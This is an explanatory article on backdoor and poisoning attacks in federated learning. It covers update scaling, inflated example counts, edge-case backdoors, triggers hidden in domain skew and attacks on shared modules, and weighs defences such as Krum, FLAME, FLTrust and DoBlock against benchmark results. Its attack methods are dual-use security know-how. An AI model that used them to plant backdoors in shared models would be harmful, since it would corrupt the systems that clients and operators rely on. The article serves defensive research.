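# Backdoor and poisoning attacks carried by new features, tasks or pretrained models entering federated learning

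## How a federated system takes in new components, and how an attack can come with them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many parties that keep their data to themselves. Each party (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the copies. The clients may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with the photos and typed words on people's phones in mind. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) list Google's and Apple's phone keyboards, medical imaging and drug discovery among its later uses.

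A federated system is expensive to set up, so its operators want to keep it running as new kinds of data appear, clients ask for new functions, and better pretrained models come out. Adding these keeps the system useful, but it also lets an attacker hide an attack in them, because the server usually cannot inspect the data behind what it receives.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it on local data and uploads the changed model, or just the change, which is called an update. The server then combines what it receives into a new global model, a step called aggregation, and starts the next round. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical phone application uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds to train.

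The default way to aggregate is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from McMahan and colleagues' paper. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe it as the most used rule. If client k returns the weights wₖ after training on nₖ examples, and n is the total number of examples, the new global model is

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

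Suppose ten clients hold 100 examples each, and one weight of the model is currently 0.50. Nine honest clients train and return 0.52. An attacker controls the tenth client and wants the averaged weight to be 1.50. If the tenth client returns 1.50, the average is only (9 × 0.52 + 1.50) / 10 = 0.618, because the honest clients' values mostly dilute the attack. If it returns 10.32, the average is exactly 1.50.

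Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that whenever the server combines updates by a fixed weighted sum, a single malicious participant who knows the other updates can make the result anything they choose. Real attackers rarely know the other updates, but they can guess that these are small. This is roughly true once the model has converged, as Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) assume in their experiments in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*.

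A client can gain influence less conspicuously by overstating its number of examples, nₖ, because FedAvg relies on clients to report this number themselves. If the tenth client returned 1.50 and reported 8,100 examples instead of 100, its share of the average would rise from 10% to 90%, and the averaged model weight would be about 1.40. For this reason, *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) counts every client equally, whatever size it reports.

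### Who holds what

The example above is horizontal federated learning, in which every client has the same kind of record about different people or items. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different columns of data about the same people. Avent and colleagues give the example of a bank and a retailer in one city that share some customers. Usually only one party holds the labels, which are the answers the model must learn to predict. The parties exchange intermediate results computed from their columns instead of whole models.

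Clients' data differ because a client is typically one user, one place or one stretch of time. Avent and colleagues separate five kinds of difference:

- The inputs vary: people write the same word with a different slant.
- The labels vary in frequency: kangaroos appear in Australia and in zoos.
- The same label looks different: parked cars are under snow in some regions only. Differences of this kind between clients are called domain skew in what follows.
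- The same input deserves different labels, as when two users would finish a sentence differently.
- Some clients simply have far more data than others.

All of this happens in ordinary federated learning with honest clients. It matters for security because most defences look for updates that differ from the rest, and honest clients with unusual data send such updates too.

### Poisoning and backdoors

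Poisoning means corrupting training data or updates so that the trained model misbehaves. In data poisoning, the attacker can only alter the data, for instance by changing labels. An attacker who controls the client's software is more powerful because they can send the server any update. Avent and colleagues point out that poisoned data also reach the server as an altered update, so a defence that stopped every malicious update would also stop data poisoning.

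Some poisoning aims to degrade the model in general, and a drop in accuracy reveals it. A backdoor instead adds hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Under Nguyen and colleagues' definition, the poisoned model gives the attacker's answer on those inputs and agrees with the clean model on all others. The pattern that activates the behaviour is called the trigger. It may be a few altered pixels or something already present in the world, such as racing stripes on a car.

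Researchers measure a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Main-task accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs. If 950 of 1,000 images with the trigger get the attacker's label, the ASR is 95%. Main-task accuracy may be unchanged, in which case a server that tests its model only on ordinary inputs will not detect the backdoor.

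### The defences

An update is a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. Most defences during training check its direction, its length or both. Dropping, limiting or down-weighting updates that look abnormal is called robust aggregation.

Krum, an outlier filter from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps one update per round. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the update with the smallest total becomes the global one. Here n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers the server must tolerate. The proof that Krum tolerates them requires 2f + 2 < n, so ten clients can include at most three attackers. It also requires honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) objects that this second condition is false for federated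 learning, where clients' data differ by design. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) also reports that an attack by someone who knew Krum's rule raised its error on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%.

FLAME, the defence of Nguyen and colleagues, filters more gently and then adds two steps. The server first groups updates by direction, requires the main group to contain more than half of the clients, and discards whatever falls outside it. Making an update longer does not help an attacker pass this filter, since length does not affect direction. The server then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median. Finally, it adds random noise in proportion to that median, which is meant to remove backdoors whose updates were close enough to honest ones to pass the first two steps. The accompanying proof covers linear models, and the support for deep networks is experimental.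 The majority rule can also be a problem in a changing system, because updates from a few honest clients with new data may well point in a different direction from the rest, and the filter would then discard them too.

**Norm clipping with noise** limits the norm, or length, of each update. The server sets a bound M and scales any longer update down to length M. In the example with ten clients, the attacker's change was 9.82 and each honest change was 0.02. With M = 0.10, the new weight would be 0.528, close to the honest result of 0.52. The server often adds a little random noise afterwards.

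Sun and colleagues tested a bound on the length of client updates, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each round had 30 clients, including one attacker who trained the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Most honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss on the main task. A bound of 5 did not stop it, though adding noise as well helped. They give no rule for choosing the bound.

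*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping cut backdoor accuracy on a standard image dataset from 90% to 26%, but left it at 62%, 60% and 70% on three backdoor tasks in Reddit comments. Noise lowered the first two only to 57% and 55%. More noise would remove more of the backdoor, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that noise strong enough to remove it alone badly damages ordinary performance.

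**Comparison with trusted data.** In Cao and colleagues' FLTrust method, the server collects a small clean dataset and computes its own update from it every round. Each client's update gets a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the server's update, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all client updates to the length of its own update and averages them, weighted by trust score. With fewer than 100 clean examples and 60% of clients malicious, a much larger share than any majority rule can tolerate, the model's error on handwritten digits stayed at 4%, the same as FedAvg with no attack. The clean data must not differ too much from the clients' overall data, but a dataset gathered before a new task arrived contains no examples of that task.

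**Pruning after training.** Some backdoors rely on neurons that ordinary inputs hardly activate. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), each client ranks the neurons of one layer by how active they are on its own data. The server averages the rankings, removes the least active neurons until accuracy starts to fall, and then limits extreme weights. On small images of clothing, this reduced the average ASR from 99.7% to 1.9% and test accuracy by 5.5%. A version with some retraining after the pruning reduced accuracy by 1.7% and left an ASR of 6.4%. Pruning alone was unreliable. It removed a backdoor that turned 9s into 1s but failed on one that turned 9s into 5s, because in some cases the backdoor and the ordinary task use the same neurons. Malicious clients can also send false rankings. A variant in which each client only votes to keep or remove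 each neuron limits how much they can distort the result.

These defences are old for this field, but researchers still test new attacks against several of them. The experiments in *DOPA* (2025), a paper on backdoors from a single client, use norm clipping, clipping with noise and FLAME. They also include a defence based on distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of others on a shared set of examples, so the server never averages the clients' weights.

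### What secure aggregation hides

So far the server could examine each client's update, but updates can leak private information. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) argues that the server needs only sums of the updates to average them. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal only those sums.

*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) briefly explains secure aggregation. Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each upload looks like noise on its own, but the masks cancel in the total. The protocol can recover the missing masks when up to a third of the devices drop out midway. Flower, a software framework for federated learning, includes two ready-made versions, described in its *Secure Aggregation Protocols* documentation.

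In the example with ten clients, the server would receive ten scrambled numbers and learn only that they add up to 15.0. It would set the weight to 1.50, as the attacker intended, and could not tell that one client had sent 10.32. Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all compare individual updates, so none of them works in its basic form. One partial remedy is for clients to prove cryptographically that their updates stay within a length limit, which would make clipping possible again, but Avent and colleagues describe efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem. Another is a version of FLAME that runs under encryption, which Nguyen and colleagues built. Pruning is less affected because it needs only averaged rankings after training.

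### New knowledge and the trust it assumes

*Federated Learning with New Knowledge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for adding things to a running system that it was not built for. It describes a system by its features (the inputs), tasks, models and aggregation algorithms, and defines new knowledge as a value of any of these that the system has not had before. Features are new at time t if the set present then, Xᵗ, is not contained in X¹ ∪ … ∪ Xᵗ⁻¹. Examples would be the first night scenes captured by a car's camera, or a disease that no hospital in the federation had recorded. New knowledge often comes from clients, which may join or leave at any time.

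The definition requires only that something be new, regardless of where it came from or whether anyone has tampered with it, and the methods in the survey likewise address only novelty. For features, detectors flag unfamiliar inputs so that the system can adapt to them. Most new data are unlabeled, so adaptation often relies on labels the model predicts. For tasks, the main approach is federated continual learning, in which new classes arrive over time and the model must learn them without forgetting the old ones.

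A new pretrained model can enter a federation in two ways. A foundation model, which is a large pretrained model reused for many purposes, can run on the server and transfer what it has learned to the existing model. Or the federation can switch to a new pretrained architecture, perhaps freezing its weights and training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

Wang and colleagues assume that the server and all clients are honest and that no feature, task, model or algorithm carries an attack. They explain that all the related work they found makes the same assumption. Near the end they set out what could go wrong without it. Poisoned features may pass as new ones and, with no tool to detect them, simply enter the system. Malicious clients may train for tasks that harm society, which someone must then tell apart from benign new tasks. New models may contain backdoors. (Their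 concern about new algorithms is mostly a different one, that some of them let an attacker reconstruct private data.)

Wang and colleagues give this warning in a few sentences of their survey, but they build no attack and measure no defence to test it. The warning is plausible because outlier filters treat unfamiliar updates as suspect, while a system open to new knowledge has to let some of them through. Experiments are needed to find out how much damage an attacker could do this way. The table lists nine routes and what a server without secure aggregation can see on each.

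| What enters | Who brings it | What the server can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare inputs with false labels | A client | The client's update |
| Inputs with a trigger that resembles domain skew | A client | The client's update |
| Poisoned feature columns | A partner in vertical learning | Intermediate results computed from the columns |
| A poisoned new task | A client | The client's update |
| A backdoor that builds up while the data change | A client, over many rounds | One update per round |
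| A harmful task | A client | The update if the client trains; nothing if it only uses the model |
| Synthetic data from a compromised foundation model | The organiser, using an outside model | The generated examples |
| A backdoored checkpoint (a saved model) or adapter | An outside publisher or a client | The weights, without the data behind them |
| A pretrained model awaiting inspection | An outside publisher | The weights, and the model's answers to test inputs |

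## Rare inputs taught with false labels: the edge-case backdoor

Suppose one client of a photo classifier has pictures of an airline's planes that no other client has. Labeling them as airplanes teaches the system a new feature, but labeling them as trucks may give it a backdoor. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) ran this attack and four similar ones in *Attack of the Tails*. They were replying to Sun and colleagues, whose experiments suggested that clipping updates and adding a little noise would stop most backdoors.

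### Why the false label survives

Wang and colleagues call an input an edge case if it is very unlikely to appear in the data that clients normally hold. Formally, a set of examples, labelled correctly or not, is a p-edge-case set if P(x) ≤ p for every input x in it, where P is the distribution of ordinary inputs and p is small but above zero. They exclude p = 0 because inputs that never occur are easier to detect.

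Any single photograph is improbable, so "Attack of the Tails" compares probability densities to judge how rare an input is. It fits a statistical model to the internal activations of a digit classifier. Under this model, digits from old Swedish church records had far lower densities than digits from the standard test set.

Honest clients gradually remove a backdoor when they train on the same inputs with the correct labels, but few clients have those inputs if they are rare. In the airline experiment, 200 clients hold 50,000 photos between them. If a kind of picture occurs once in 100,000 photos, the expected number of correctly labeled examples in the whole federation is 0.5. The server's test set probably lacks such pictures too, so main-task accuracy does not reveal the attack.

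To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave some of the rare examples, correctly labelled, to honest clients. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held a larger share of these examples, though it was still fairly strong when they held half.

The attacker does not have to tamper with anything after training. An ordinary picture of the plane activates the backdoor, whoever submits it.

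### The attack and the defences it passed

| Data | Rare inputs | False answer | Clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" | 200 |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 7s from Swedish church records | "1" | 3,383 |
| Larger photos (ImageNet) | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated class | 1,000 |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" | 1,948 |
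| Reddit comments | Phrases about Athens | An unflattering next word | 80,000 |

The attack comes in three versions, which differ in how much of the client the attacker controls:

- **Black-box.** The attacker can only replace the client's data, and the normal software then trains on a mixture of rare and ordinary examples. The ordinary ones keep the model accurate elsewhere and make the update less conspicuous.
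- **Projected gradient descent (PGD).** The attacker also controls the training software. It repeatedly pulls the model back to within a fixed distance of the current global model, so the update never becomes long enough for the server to clip.
- **PGD with model replacement.** The attacker also scales the update up to cancel the honest clients' contributions, like the client that returned 10.32 in the earlier example. The scaled update must still fit under the length limit, so the change has to be tiny to begin with.

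Wang and colleagues report that these backdoors work when 0.5% to 1% of all clients are malicious. They tested defences on the planes, the digits and the tweets, with one attacker taking part in every tenth round. The defences included norm clipping, noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best. RFA replaces the average with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

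With carefully tuned limits on update length, the PGD attacks got past every defence tested. Krum even helped them, because whenever it picked the attacker's update, it discarded the honest ones. The black-box attack got past clipping and RFA, though more slowly. Krum blocked it on both the plane and tweet tasks, while Multi-Krum blocked it only on the plane task.

A narrower network was harder to backdoor than a wider one, but it was also worse at its main task. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their attacks defeat every possible defence.

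### What the theory rules out

A backdoor changes a model's weights. An adversarial example leaves the weights alone: someone alters an input slightly, and the unmodified model gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues proved a link between the two for fully connected networks. Suppose that altering each rare input by a length of at most ε is enough to produce the attacker's answer. Then a change to the weights W of a single layer can produce that answer on the unaltered rare inputs, while every ordinary example in the training data keeps its old answer. The size of the change is bounded:

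‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε · √m / ρ

Here m is the number of rare examples, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations entering the layer, which is low when some examples produce nearly identical activations. With ε = 0.1, m = 4 and ρ = 2, the weights need to change by at most 0.1. The proof constructs new weights so that the layer's output for each rare input equals its previous output for the altered version of that input. The later layers then receive the same values as they did for the altered version and give the same wrong answer.

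The theorem implies that if no small change to a network's weights can backdoor it, the network has no adversarial examples of the corresponding size. Wang and colleagues call defending against adversarial examples a major open problem and conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard.

The proof's assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to working systems. The proof requires the examples' activations to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples, ordinary and rare together. With 50,000 training photos, the layer would need more than 50,000 inputs, but the last layer of Wang and colleagues' photo classifier has 512. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. Experiments have to test whether a client can move the global model to those weights despite clipping and filters. The theorem is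 therefore a reason to doubt that any training rule can exclude all backdoors, but it does not rule out defences that make them rare or hard to plant.

Their other main result is that detecting a backdoor can be NP-hard even for a defender who has both the trained network f and a function g that gives the right answer for every input, because deciding whether f and g differ anywhere is NP-hard. The proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, a standard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless the formula has a solution. A fast method for comparing networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method for 3-SAT exists.

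If that belief is correct, this rules out a quick check that is right for every possible network. It does not imply that backdoors in typical trained networks are hard to find, because NP-hardness describes the worst case. The question is also stricter than the one an operator faces, because every real classifier makes some mistakes even without an attack, and so differs from g somewhere. Operators also don't have g.

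Wang and colleagues add that searches guided by gradients can fail. Their example compares a network that always outputs zero with one that does so unless the average of its n inputs, each between 0 and 1, passes a threshold. The published proof sets the threshold at one half and calls the inputs above it exponentially rare. This is a slip, since the average of uniformly random inputs exceeds one half exactly half of the time. A threshold of three quarters repairs the argument: the chance of exceeding it is at most e^(−n/8), which for an image of 28 by 28 pixels is less than one in 10⁴². Everywhere else both networks output zero and have zero slope, so a search that starts from a random input has nothing to follow. But random pixels look like static, and a defender who starts from real photographs of unusual things has better chances than this. (Undetectable backdoors planted by a model's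 supplier are a separate problem, which comes up with pretrained models.)

### Honest clients caught by the filter

Krum stopped the black-box attack on the planes. To see whether it also blocked honest clients, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures among the attacker and ten honest clients and recorded whose updates the server accepted. Krum never accepted an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several honest clients with these pictures were in the same round.

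In a second experiment, about 90 clients had similar data, and one honest client had 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. With the Krum defence, the server rejected both the attacker and this client, and the model did poorly on WOW planes. Without a defence, the server accepted both, so the model learned both the new airline and the backdoor. Wang and colleagues measure fairness as the lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by the highest, and this ratio was clearly lower with Krum.

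Krum keeps only one update per round, so each of the 90 clients would be chosen less than once on average during the 50 rounds of the attack, whatever its data. The Multi-Krum result is better evidence, because Multi-Krum accepts most of the updates in a round and still accepted far fewer from clients with unfamiliar planes.

Adding noise had a similar side effect. Enough noise to stop the backdoor also reduced accuracy on photos in general, and reduced it more on photos of Southwest planes.

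A filter based on the distance between updates cannot distinguish a new feature from a backdoor, because that distance does not reveal whether the label on an unfamiliar plane is true. Multi-Krum's behaviour hints at a compromise of accepting something new once several clients submit it independently, but an attacker who controls several clients could imitate that.

The backdoor would harm the same people who lose out. Wang and colleagues mention ethnic groups with few images in the data and people whose handwriting is uncommon in the United States, where most data may come from.

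### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that research on poisoning assumes far too many malicious clients. Two of the four authors work at Google, which trains its Gboard phone keyboard with federated learning. In the attacks the paper reviews, up to 25% of clients are malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so that would mean 250 million phones.

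Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients if they only alter data, and 0.01% if they control the training software. For Gboard, that is a million phones and 100,000 respectively. An attacker who bought the phones would pay about $25 each, or $2.5 million for 100,000, and would then have to break their protections, evade malware detection and keep engineers adapting to Google's changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could instead steal passwords or commit bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might control more than 10% of clients, but would probably control the server as well.

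Their experiments support them for general poisoning. At the realistic maximum, altered data reduced the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 percentage points, and altered updates reduced it by 3.7. With norm clipping or another robust rule, the loss was below one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

This is a good argument against much of the literature, but it applies only partly to *Attack of the Tails*. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks that lower accuracy on all kinds of input. Such attacks have to overcome honest clients' updates in every round, whereas an edge-case backdoor changes a few predictions that those updates hardly affect.

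The gap in numbers is also smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues varied how often an attacker took part, down to once in 100 rounds, and report that the model still learned the backdoor if training ran long enough. With ten clients per round, as in most of their tasks, 0.1% of updates are then malicious. This equals the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for altered data, but it is ten times their maximum for altered software. It is unclear how well the result applies to production, where rounds are much larger and one attacker makes up far less than a tenth of the participants.

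Small federations can't rely on the percentage of compromised members being very low, since one compromised hospital among 20 is already 5%. For these federations, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that contracts and professionally maintained software make an attack on the updates unlikely. That is plausible for a fixed group of institutions, but a federation that keeps admitting new members has to establish that these safeguards hold for each one.

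Attack papers have not changed much in this respect. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests attacker shares of 10%, 15% and 25%, and describes the lowest as "as few as 10% attackers".

The choice of share strongly affects results. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a critical survey), examined attacks that split a trigger among several clients. Adding attackers while keeping the trigger whole raised the ASR in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average depending on the setup. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, which earlier papers had credited for the strength of these attacks, changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In one setup, a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers, so the number of poisoned updates seems to matter more than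 the number of clients sending them. These tests used patches added to images, and edge-case backdoors may behave differently.

### Results from the 2025 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues plot their success rates as curves over the rounds. Two later benchmarks give single figures, though with many more attackers. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made 10% of clients malicious, let the server pick clients at random, and attacked an already trained model for 300 rounds. The table shows the edge-case ASR averaged over the last 30 rounds.

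| Aggregation rule | Small photos (CIFAR-10) | Handwriting (FEMNIST) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg, all clients weighted equally | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| Norm clipping | 46.8% | 93.8% |
| Median of each weight | 50.7% | 88.5% |
| Trimmed mean (drops the extreme values of each weight) | 57.3% | 93.0% |
| RFA | 54.0% | 96.5% |
| Krum | 32.5% | 96.5% |
| FoolsGold (down-weights clients whose updates are too alike) | 14.5% | 95.0% |
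| Robust Learning Rate | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Most of the rules made little difference, and on handwriting only Robust Learning Rate helped. It reverses the change to any weight when too few clients agree on the direction. On the photos it was erratic, and the attack success rate (ASR) reached 100% at some point in the run. By design, it should also hinder the model from learning anything found only in a few honest clients' data.

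On handwriting with FedAvg, the edge-case backdoor stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 48 rounds for a fixed pixel pattern. Dao and colleagues suggest that the model memorises an artificial pattern, while rare inputs have natural features that later training disturbs less. The results on photos do not fit this explanation, because the edge-case backdoor barely reached 50% and the fixed pattern lasted 263 rounds.

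Dao and colleagues also used the photos to test defences that try to identify malicious updates. FLAME caught 7% of the malicious edge-case updates, and only 2.6% of the updates it discarded were malicious. At least one in ten updates was malicious in the rounds they scored, so discarding updates at random would have been more accurate. FLAME evidently discarded updates from honest clients with unusual data more readily than those from attackers. Multi-Krum was the most accurate detector, with 83.5% on both measures, but it had been given the number of attackers in each round. The ASR with Multi-Krum was still 35.4%.

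Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in their survey *SoK*. The edge-case attack's average success rate across the defences was 59.7% on handwritten digits and 40.5% on CIFAR-10. Raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% increased the success rate only slightly, which suggests that this attack gains less than others from extra malicious clients.

Filters did better in their tests. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum reduced the average ASR of seven data-poisoning attacks from 57.9% to 8.6%, and FLAME reduced it to 17.9%. These averages probably overstate how well the filters work against edge-case attacks, because some of the seven attacks enlarge their updates, which makes them easier to catch.

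Zhang and colleagues also show that filtering can reduce accuracy when clients' data differ. In one set of tests on handwritten digits under attack, Krum's main-task accuracy was 94.5% when clients had similar data, close to the 95.2% of plain averaging. When clients held different mixtures of digits, Krum fell to 75.7%, while averaging still achieved 94.7%. They conclude that almost no robust defence exists for clients with differing data. These tests varied only which classes each client held, and they describe domain skew as underexplored.

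## A trigger hidden among differences between clients' domains

In *DoBlock*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how domain skew helps an attacker when the same class looks different across clients. They also built a defence that does not try to recognise malicious updates.

Their main example is a digit reader trained on four kinds of image: two sets of scanned handwriting (MNIST and USPS), computer-generated digits (SYN) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). A 2 has the same label at every client, but it may be handwritten at one and a photographed metal plate at another. The distribution of inputs x that have label y, written P(x|y), therefore differs between clients.

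When clients' data come from different domains, each client's training pulls the model towards the style of its own data, so honest updates spread out. This spread can hide a malicious update from a filter that measures the distances between updates. For example, a malicious update 3 units from the others stands out when honest updates are about 1 unit apart, but not when they are already 4 units apart. A filter strict enough to remove it in the second case would remove honest updates first.

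Tan and colleagues add that an attacker could design a trigger to resemble ordinary variation, such as camera noise. But their main experiments use a fixed pixel pattern, so the spread of honest updates, rather than the trigger's appearance, hides the attack there.

### What the attack needs

The experiments had 20 clients, five per domain, with two malicious clients in each domain. All 20 took part in each of the 200 rounds, and the attack ran during the last 100. Malicious clients put the trigger on half of their images and labelled those images 0. Tan and colleagues repeated the test on PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object.

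They then tested the trigger and the false labels separately, using plain averaging. The trigger with true labels gave an ASR of 1.4% on the digits and 3.8% on PACS, barely above the 0.9% and 2.7% without any attack. False labels without the trigger gave 10.2% and 22.0%, but they also lowered accuracy by 6 and 12 points, which an operator would probably notice. Both together gave 99.4% and 100%, with accuracy less than one point below normal.

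Checking labels would not catch a clean-label attack, in which the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Every label is correct, but the model can still learn to connect the trigger with that class.

### How the filters failed

The table gives averages over the four digit domains for the attack with trigger and false labels.

| Defence | Main-task accuracy | ASR |
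| --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg (no defence) | 82.0% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.4% | 98.6% |
| FLAME | 76.2% | 95.9% |
| FoolsGold | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| AlignIns (compares the directions and signs of updates) | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| MASA (checks how each model behaves when made to unlearn) | 62.2% | 34.9% |
| Multi-metrics (combines several distance measures) | 79.2% | 33.4% |
| Lockdown (each client trains only part of the weights) | 53.6% | 32.1% |
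| DoBlock | 90.2% | 0.7% |

Most defences that reduced the attack success rate to a moderate level also lost at least 20 points of accuracy. Multi-metrics was the exception, but its protection was inconsistent across datasets, and the same attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on PACS.

On PACS, FLAME scored 99.7% on photos, better than plain averaging, but 41.7% on sketches, where plain averaging scored 88.9%. The ASR against FLAME was 100% in every domain. FLAME apparently discarded many honest clients with sketches and kept attackers, and its majority rule may explain why. The rule requires a main group of at least 11 of the 20 clients, but only 12 are honest, three per domain. If the group leaves out the honest clients of one domain, only nine honest clients remain, so it must include at least two attackers. The edge-case experiments showed the same fairness conflict, but here discarding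 honest clients did not stop the attack.

The table does not show how much of the failure comes from domain skew alone, because clients also held different mixtures of classes and 40% of them were malicious. Some baselines may also have been poorly tuned, although Tan and colleagues used the recommended settings. With FLTrust, accuracy on the digits fell to 11.9%, about the level of guessing, so training must have broken down. By contrast, *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports that FLTrust and FLAME kept another backdoor's success rate between 7% and 15% on CIFAR-10 when clients held different mixtures of classes.

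### A shared style module and private classifiers

DoBlock divides the model in two. A small module called the domain infuser adjusts the style of an image, and the server averages only this module. The classifier, which maps the adjusted image to a label, never leaves the client. A round works as follows:

1. The client receives the averaged infuser. One layer of it extracts edges and textures from the image, and a small domain classifier estimates from these which domain the image belongs to.
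2. The infuser turns that estimate into a scale γ and a shift β, and applies them to features h(x) from a second layer: x̃ = γ · h(x) + β. The result x̃ has the same size as the original image.
3. The client freezes its classifier and trains the infuser. The loss is the classification error on x̃ plus a penalty for misjudging the domain.
4. The client freezes the infuser and trains its classifier on the original images. Half of the time, it adds the error on the adjusted ones.
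5. The client uploads the infuser, and the server averages all infusers, weighted by the amount of data.

An honest client's classifier therefore never trains on a trigger with a false label, and the server does not have to identify the attackers, so their number hardly matters. In one test with only one honest client per domain, the ASR was only 0.9% on the digits and 2.0% on PACS. Across eight kinds of attack, the ASR averaged below 2.5% on both datasets.

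The idea of defending against backdoors by sharing only part of the model predates DoBlock. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) found that sharing the feature-extraction layers and keeping the final layers private held the success rate of ordinary backdoors below 20%. *FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the model the same way and reports low backdoor accuracy even when 90% of clients are malicious. Both share much more of the model than DoBlock does.

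### Can the shared module carry a backdoor?

Tan and colleagues call the infuser "incapable of embedding malicious associations". They argue that it is small, that it learns style rather than classes, and that only private classifiers connect features to labels.

The training procedure does not quite match this description. In step 3, the infuser is trained on the classification error, so labels do influence it. It also contains a classifier whose output can change the whole image. This structure would allow the infuser to respond to a trigger by making the image look more like another class. An honest client's classifier would then misclassify the image without having been poisoned.

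The eight attacks are not enough to answer the question, because they are standard attacks and none targets the infuser. In an ordinary attack, the attacker's own classifier can learn the false association, which leaves little for the infuser to learn. The attacker does not share that classifier, so the backdoor mostly does not reach other clients.

Attacks on the shared part of the model have broken similar designs. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacked a system with shared feature layers and private classifiers. It poisoned only the shared layers and made the attack work with a range of possible classifiers. On MNIST, the ASR was 94%, compared with 14% for an ordinary attack. Two of the five clients in each round were malicious, the same 40% as in the DoBlock tests, but a single attacker still reached 90%. Multi-Krum reduced the ASR from 94% to 9%, but limiting the size of the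 malicious change raised it to 71%.

Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Bad-PFL* that a backdoor can remain inactive in shared layers. When they briefly retrained only the private layers on data with the trigger, the ASR rose to nearly 100%. The same retraining on an unattacked system gave about 10%, so the backdoor must already have been in the shared layers. Their own attack uses a trigger made from natural features of the target class. Honest clients' classifiers learn these features from their own clean data, so keeping the classifiers private offers little protection. The attack relies on the shared model to find these features. Against DoBlock, an attacker would have to use their own classifier as a stand-in, and it is an open question how well the resulting trigger would work in other domains.

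Even an ordinary attack can succeed. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) trained four clients on simulated engine data with shared feature layers and private final layers. One client trained the model to classify an engine as healthy whenever a certain temperature reading dipped. The ASR on honest clients ranged from 14% to 100% over five runs and averaged 63%, compared with 95% for plain averaging. Mitra and colleagues attribute the lower average to the training round they happened to take the final model from, not to the private layers.

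DoBlock's module is far smaller than the shared parts in these three studies, which may help protect it. Ye and colleagues found that sharing fewer layers lowered the ASR but also reduced accuracy somewhat. But a backdoor can still work through a small shared part. In *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025), clients shared only prompt vectors, a short learned addition to the input of a frozen image-and-text model called CLIP. With 25% of clients malicious, the ASR reached 94% on pictures of aircraft, though it was between 16% and 42% on four other datasets. All clients used the same frozen model, so the attacker knew exactly what the shared vectors would act on. With DoBlock the attacker has to guess, and this uncertainty probably protects better than the module's small size.

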